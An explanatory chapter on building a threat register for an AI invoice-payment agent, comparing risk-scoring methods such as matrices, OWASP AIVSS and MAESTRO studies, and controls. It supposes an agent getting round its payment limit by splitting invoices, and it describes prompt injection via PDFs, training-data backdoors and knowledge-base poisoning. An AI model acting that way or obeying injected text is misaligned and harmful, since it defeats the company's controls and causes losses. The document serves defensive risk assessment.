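Once operators know which layer a failure belongs to, they still need to work out how much harm it could do and what to do about it first. They usually do this in a threat register, a list with one entry for each threat.

The MAESTRO playbook's chapter *Templates* provides a card for each threat, one for each control and one for the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls). A control counts as reducing the residual risk only once it is working. Every risk that the operator accepts or postpones needs a named person responsible for it.

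The threat card describes a risk in terms of an attacker, with fields for the attack vector, the attack's complexity and what the attacker needs. An untested upgrade has none of these, so the register below records a cause and a path to a payment instead.

### Six entries for the invoice agent

| Threat | Cause | Path to a payment | Control in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model served | A gateway sends some requests to a cheaper model | The cheaper model misreads an amount | Harness compares the amount with the purchase order |
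| Untested upgrade | The provider moves an alias or forwards requests to a successor | The new model swaps day and month, so money leaves months early or late | Pinned snapshot, upgrade test |
| Provider loss | An outage, a retirement or withdrawn access | No payment leaves, and suppliers charge late fees | Staff pay urgent invoices by hand |
| Backdoor | Somebody poisoned the model's training data | A phrase in an invoice makes the model pay an accomplice | Account check, daily payment limit |
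| Prompt injection | A fraudster hides an instruction in a PDF | The model copies a false account number into the payment call | Account check |
| Out-of-scope action | The model looks for a way round an obstacle | It splits a large invoice into payments below the limit | Three tools only, no internet access, one limit for the whole invoice |

The next table adds the estimates. All the figures are illustrative, and each is the chance of a loss in one year multiplied by the size of the loss.

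| Threat | Before controls | Residual risk | Owner of the cause | What reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model served | 30% × $40,000 = $12,000 | 30% × $10,000 = $3,000 | Provider or gateway | A new gateway or a failed audit |
| Untested upgrade | 50% × $40,000 = $20,000 | 10% × $30,000 = $3,000 | Provider | A new snapshot or a retirement notice |
| Provider loss | 20% × $30,000 = $6,000 | 20% × $10,000 = $2,000 | Provider | A long outage or a change of contract |
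| Backdoor | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | Provider, or whoever supplied the weights | New weights or a published finding about the model |
| Prompt injection | 50% × $120,000 = $60,000 | 5% × $120,000 = $6,000 | Operator, which lets strangers' documents in | A new type of document or a new attack |
| Out-of-scope action | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | 5% × $60,000 = $3,000 | Operator, which grants the permissions | A new tool or a more capable model |

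The provider is responsible for the cause of most entries, but the operator owns the residual risk in all six because it is accountable for the payments. In this company, the risk owner might be the head of accounts.

The residual risk figure should be calculated from the controls. For the backdoor, suppose the accomplice is a registered supplier who bills for goods that never arrive, so the account check passes. If the harness limits payments to $100,000 a day and someone notices after five days, the loss is at most $500,000.

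### How a matrix can reverse the order

Many companies score risks with a likelihood-impact matrix instead of money. The analyst rates each threat from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiplies the ratings. This is a typical set of scales, again illustrative:

| Rating | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 2% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 2% to 10% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | $100,000 to $500,000 |
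| 4 | 40% to 80% | $500,000 to $2 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over $2 million |

Applied to the register before controls, they give these scores:

| Threat | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 × 3 = 12 | $60,000 |
| Untested upgrade | 4 × 2 = 8 | $20,000 |
| Wrong model served | 3 × 2 = 6 | $12,000 |
| Out-of-scope action | 2 × 3 = 6 | $10,000 |
| Provider loss | 3 × 2 = 6 | $6,000 |
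| Backdoor | 1 × 5 = 5 | $50,000 |

The backdoor ranks last by score but second by expected loss. It would cause 125 times the loss of the untested upgrade and is one-fiftieth as likely, so its expected loss is 2.5 times as large. But its impact rating is only 2.5 times as high and its likelihood rating is a quarter as high, so it scores 5 against the upgrade's 8.

The fault is in the multiplication. Each step on these scales stands for several times as much as the step below, so the ratings behave roughly like logarithms, and logarithms of quantities that multiply should be added:

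$$\log(p \times L) = \log p + \log L$$

Here $p$ is the chance and $L$ the loss. If every step on both scales stood for the same multiple, adding the ratings would put threats in roughly the right order, but only roughly, because one cell covers a wide range of chances and losses. A 0.1% chance of losing $2.5 million and a 1.9% chance of losing $50 million are both rated 1 for chance and 5 for loss, although the second expected loss is 380 times the first.

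A $5 million loss could close a small company, so the expected loss of $50,000 understates how much the owners should care. The 1% probability is also a guess. If the true chance of a backdoor loss is below 0.4%, the untested upgrade is the larger risk instead, and nobody has the data to distinguish 0.4% from 1% for a particular model. It is better to write down a range of probabilities and note which decisions would change within it.

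### Equal inputs, unequal ratings

Some published ratings don't follow a fixed matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysis of OpenAI's Responses API gives each threat a rating, with the likelihood and impact behind it in brackets.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Low | Extremely high | High |
| Backdoor | Low | Potentially very high | Medium |
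| Model extraction | Medium | Potentially high | Medium |
| Unauthorised tool access | Medium | Potentially high | High |

The first two ratings may be defensible. Poisoning can also cause bias and general malfunction, so it covers more kinds of harm than a backdoor, and "extremely" may mean more than "potentially very". The last two rows are harder to defend because their inputs are the same. The impact of extraction depends on how sensitive the model and its training data are, but the impact of unauthorised access depends on the tool in much the same way.

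The Cloud Security Alliance calls the analysis a theoretical exercise, and the inconsistency does little harm if the ratings are used only for brainstorming. It matters more if a company copies the ratings into a risk register and funds only the threats marked High. The company would then pay for protection against poisoned data but not against the backdoor that the data creates.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

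OWASP has a more elaborate method, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the technical severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. It then raises the score according to what the agent can do and lowers it if controls are in place.

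Let $B$ be the CVSS base score, $F$ the sum of ten ratings of the agent, $T$ a threat multiplier and $M$ a mitigation factor. The uplift $U$ and final score $S$ are

$$U = (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T, \qquad S = (B + U) \times M.$$

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. $T$ is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. OWASP sets the defaults at 0.97 for $T$ and 1.00 for $M$, so an analyst must justify any lower $M$ with tested controls.

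Each of the ten factors gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Here are plausible ratings for the invoice agent:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | Pays without a human signature |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can write, but only through one narrow payment tool |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Text decides which tool the agent calls |
| Context | 0.5 | Uses invoices and purchase orders only |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Output varies, but the harness limits it |
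| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record the calls but not the full reasoning |
| Memory | 0.5 | Lasts for one invoice |
| Changing identity | 0 | Uses one fixed account |
| Other agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Cannot change its own code or prompt |

The sum is 4.5. Suppose a prompt-injection flaw has a base score of 6.0 and a working demonstration exists. The uplift is $4 \times 0.45 \times 0.97 = 1.746$, and the final score is 7.7 with no mitigation, 6.4 with partial mitigation and 5.2 with strong mitigation. AIVSS uses the CVSS bands, so the unmitigated score is High (7.0 to 8.9) and the other two are Medium (4.0 to 6.9).

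Strong mitigation multiplies a finding's score by 0.67. Since no score can exceed 10, the finding then scores at most 6.7, so a "strong" rating alone keeps it out of the High and Critical bands. But a finding that would score 6.0 without mitigation stays at Medium however good the control is, because $6.0 \times 0.67$ is 4.02. OWASP doesn't let the mitigation factor go below 0.67 because it thinks no control can remove all the risk that comes from an agent's unpredictability. It describes the figure as provisional until companies report how well their controls work.

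The score depends on which inputs an analyst changes to account for human approval. If a person has to sign every payment, the autonomy rating falls from 1 to 0, but the score falls only from 7.7 to 7.4, which is still High. If the analyst also counts the same signature as strong mitigation, the score falls to 4.9.

OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its core risks. The base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores all lie between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. The largest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an example in which an attacker gradually steers an online assistant with no tools into giving inaccurate answers. All ten examples assume weak or no mitigation, so they don't show how the method ranks a well-defended agent. But if an operator's undefended threats all score High or Critical, the scores are little help in choosing which to fix first.

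OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank risks but don't measure the differences between them. It advises users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, although a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, still matters. In the invoice example, moving one factor by half a step changes the score by about 0.2 points, so two analysts who differ by half a step on two factors would be about 0.4 points apart, enough to cross that boundary. The formula also adds ten ordinal ratings with equal weight, which is close to the averaging OWASP warns against.

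The advice attached to the scores is more useful than the exact scores. If the uplift is much larger than the base score, the operator should restrict what the agent may do instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. This advice suits the model layer well because an operator can't patch a hosted model.

AIVSS fits some register entries better than others. It suits prompt injection, which involves the kind of attacker and exploit that CVSS is designed around. Its threat multiplier doesn't apply when a provider ends a contract, because there is no attacker or exploit. OWASP does score one defect that has no attacker, an agent that fails to write its logs, so an analyst could probably extend the method to an untested upgrade, but estimating the loss in money would be easier. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees instead of arithmetic.

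### Ten scored threats and two tests

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that watches a computer network for faults and attacks. They scored ten threats with the rule

$$R = P \times I \times E,$$

where $P$ is likelihood, $I$ is impact and $E$ is exploitability, or how easily an attacker could carry out the threat. Each is 1, 2 or 3.

Likelihood and exploitability overlap because attackers are more likely to try what is easy, so the rule partly counts ease of attack twice. It also does little to separate the threats. Zambare and colleagues give 9 as an example of a high-priority score, and all ten of their threats score at least 9.

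They tested two. Resource exhaustion had the maximum score, 27. They replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, and the agent's dashboard, which normally updated every seven or eight seconds, slowed to more than 13. (Another passage seems to describe the delay as thirteenfold.)

In the other test, the researchers poisoned the agent's knowledge base, a threat that had scored 9, by writing 20 false records of serious attacks into its history file. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy attack and recorded traffic for much longer than usual, which slowed its analysis.

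These tests show that both attacks can affect this agent, but not that the scores are right. Two of the ten threats are too few to check the ranking, and neither test measured how likely an attack was. The second result also conflicts with its score. Zambare and colleagues rated the exploitability of knowledge-base poisoning as low, but after the test they called it a low-effort attack. A high exploitability rating would have raised the score to 27, level with the top threat. The low rating may have reflected the difficulty of getting access to the file, which the test didn't measure because the researchers already had access.

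Neither test attacked the model, so the study gives operators no evidence that MAESTRO scores predict harm at the model layer. Manipulation of the model's step-by-step reasoning, which scored 18, is the only threat in the scoring table with layer 1 as its main layer. Backdoored models come under supply-chain compromise, which scored 12.

A better test would be to choose several high-scoring and several low-scoring threats, give an independent team the same number of hours to attempt each, and compare the damage. If the low-scoring threats did as much damage as the high-scoring ones, the company should stop using the scores to set priorities. For threats that don't involve an attacker, the company would need to check the scores against a record of actual losses, which may take years to collect.

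### Would another analyst reach the same result?

A risk score is of limited use if it depends on who assigns it. Zambare and colleagues give four of their ten threats different main layers in two tables of the same paper, so even one team's judgements can vary.

An operator can measure agreement on its own agents. Two analysts work separately, then compare the threats they found and the ratings they gave. Suppose Anna finds 12 threats and Ben finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 16. If they searched independently, a method that biologists use to count fish estimates the total:

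$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

About four threats would then be missing from both lists. This estimate is probably too low if the analysts used the same checklist, because they would tend to miss the same threats. For example, if the checklist left out model substitution, the analysts could produce identical lists that both omit it.

For ratings, simple agreement can mislead, since two people who rate almost everything High will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

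$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of threats on which the analysts agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 65% and chance would give 45%, kappa is about 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With agreement this low, it would be unwise to let a one-step difference in rating decide what gets funded.

The operator can make the same comparison with a language model as the analyst, running it several times and comparing its lists with a person's. Consistent lists from one model are weak evidence of completeness, since the runs share the model's blind spots, and a second model may share many of them. *Templates* includes a disclaimer that AI-generated threat models may contain errors, omissions or invented content, and that a qualified person must review them before anyone bases a decision on them. The reviewer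 should ideally list some threats before reading the model's, since people find it hard to notice what a fluent document has left out.

### Reassessment in the build pipeline

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody gives the agent a new tool. Leath and Huang describe a program called TITO that repeats part of the assessment whenever a developer proposes a change to the code. It works roughly like this:

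1. The program scans the code for calls to a model, tools, memory and stored secrets, and traces how data moves between them.
2. It assigns the threats it finds to MAESTRO layers.
3. It compares the result with the version already in use and lists only the threats that the change adds or alters.
4. It posts that list beside the proposed change, and blocks the change if a threat reaches a set severity.

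On a sample agent with five tools, the scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Showing only new threats helps because developers soon ignore a tool that repeats warnings. Leath and Huang, who built the tool, don't report how many threats it misses or how many of its alarms are false.

Inconsistent ratings also do more harm when changes are blocked automatically. A company that uses the Cloud Security Alliance's ratings and blocks anything rated High would block a change that exposes the agent to poisoned data but allow one that exposes it to a backdoor.

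TITO reads only code and covers only layers 1 to 3. For a hosted model, the code at layer 1 is little more than a model name and an address. The scan can check that the name is a snapshot, not an alias, and that the model's output passes through the account check on its way to the bank. It can't inspect the weights, the provider's filters or the route through the gateway, so many of the events that should reopen the register never appear as a proposed change.

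| Event | Change in the operator's code? | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator adds a tool or raises the payment limit | Yes | Scan of the change |
| The operator moves to a new snapshot | Yes | Scan, then the upgrade test |
| The provider moves an alias | No | Model name in the reply, daily test invoices |
| The provider changes its filters or serving software | No | Daily test invoices, count of refusals |
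| The gateway reroutes requests | No | Substitution audit |
| The provider announces a retirement | No | Daily check of the shutdown date |
| Researchers find a backdoor in the model | No | A person who reads security notices |

The operator can cover most of the lower rows with a daily job that reduces the agent's permissions if a check fails, until somebody has reviewed the failure. The Cloud Security Alliance lists a "system fingerprint" among the API's monitoring outputs. If a provider returns such a label for its serving configuration, the harness can log it and raise an alert when it changes, though the operator still has to trust the provider to report it accurately.

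Even software on the operator's own machines can change between scans. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), a malicious version of LiteLLM, the gateway program, was available for three hours in March 2026, and there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A build that always fetches the newest version would have installed it without any change to the company's own code. Pinning the version avoids this but requires reviewing updates by hand. *Templates* schedules reviews of residual risk at intervals from a month for Critical risks to a year for Low ones. That is far too slow for a three-hour attack, so the events that trigger a review matter more than the schedule.

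### Which controls to put first

The playbook's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* ranks controls by severity × likelihood × implementation gap, divided by cost. This has the same problem as the matrix, because it treats a control rated High for cost as three times as expensive as one rated Low, when it may be a hundred times as expensive. A simpler start is to count how many register entries each control reduces.

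| Control | Entries reduced | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator alone** | | |
| Check account and amount against company records | 5 | All except provider loss |
| Limits per invoice, per supplier and per day | 5 | All except provider loss |
| Human approval outside the model for new bank details and large sums | 5 | All except provider loss |
| Few tools and no internet access | 3 | Backdoor, prompt injection, out-of-scope action |
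| Daily test invoices | 2 | Wrong model, untested upgrade |
| Tested plan for paying by hand | 1 | Provider loss |
| **With the provider's help** | | |
| Signed evidence of which model wrote each call | 2 | Wrong model, untested upgrade |
| Fixed snapshots and long notice | 2 | Untested upgrade, provider loss |
| Training to resist injection and stay in scope | 2 | Prompt injection, out-of-scope action |
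| Screening of training data and tests for backdoors | 1 | Backdoor |

The top three controls all act between the model's reply and the bank, so they work regardless of what made the reply wrong. The operator can apply them without asking anyone. Controls that need the provider's cooperation each deal with a particular cause, so they reduce fewer entries.

The number of entries a control covers is only a rough guide to its priority. The top three controls cover the same five entries, so after the first of them, the next choice should be the plan for paying by hand. That plan ranks last among the operator's own controls, but it is the only one of them that helps when the provider disappears. Counts also depend on how the analyst divides up the threats. Leath and Huang report that TITO produced 204 recommendations for one agent, and that securing stored data and secrets addressed nearly half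 of all the threats it had found. That share may reflect what a code scanner is good at finding as much as it reflects the agent.

Published lists of remedies can make the best controls hard to find by filing them under another threat. For poisoning, the Cloud Security Alliance leaves most of the work to OpenAI and suggests that users fine-tune on trusted data. For backdoors, it suggests that users test many unusual inputs. Both suggestions are weak because backdoors have survived clean fine-tuning in experiments and guessing triggers rarely works. Two much stronger controls, checking a tool call's arguments and requiring human confirmation, appear in the same document under tool misuse at layer 3.

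*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency", meaning more permissions or autonomy than the task needs, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, adds that hidden instructions to a model should not be the only control on what it is authorised to do. A system prompt that forbids payments above $20,000 therefore does not replace a limit in the harness.

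Approval should be kept separate from the model in the same way. The harness should determine when approval is needed and show the reviewer the supplier's record and the original invoice instead of the model's summary. Only a person's answer should release the payment, and the model should have no way to supply that answer.

Under a rule published by Meta, as Help Net Security explains it, an agent that works without human approval may do at most two of three things: read private data, take in text from unvetted sources, and send information outside the system. The invoice agent does all three, so on a strict reading a person should approve every payment, which would remove most of the reason for having the agent. A reasonable compromise is to let it pay without approval only when the account is already on record and the amount matches a purchase order, because a fraudster then can't choose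 where the money goes. A person reviews everything else. If 3% of 10,000 invoices a year fall outside those conditions, staff have 300 to review, or a little more than one each working day.

The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* also requires at least one preventive and one detective control for every High or Critical threat. For the backdoor, the account check and the payment limit prevent or contain the loss, but the register has no detective control yet. A weekly comparison of payments with delivery records would provide one, and would also catch a dishonest supplier who had not tampered with the model.

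The residual figures then show how much a further control is worth. With the checks in place, the expected loss from the wrong-model entry is $3,000 a year. If a server that signs each reply costs $20,000 a year more than an ordinary one, it isn't worth buying for that entry alone. It could well be worth buying for a company that pays new suppliers every day, since the company has no earlier record to compare their account numbers with.
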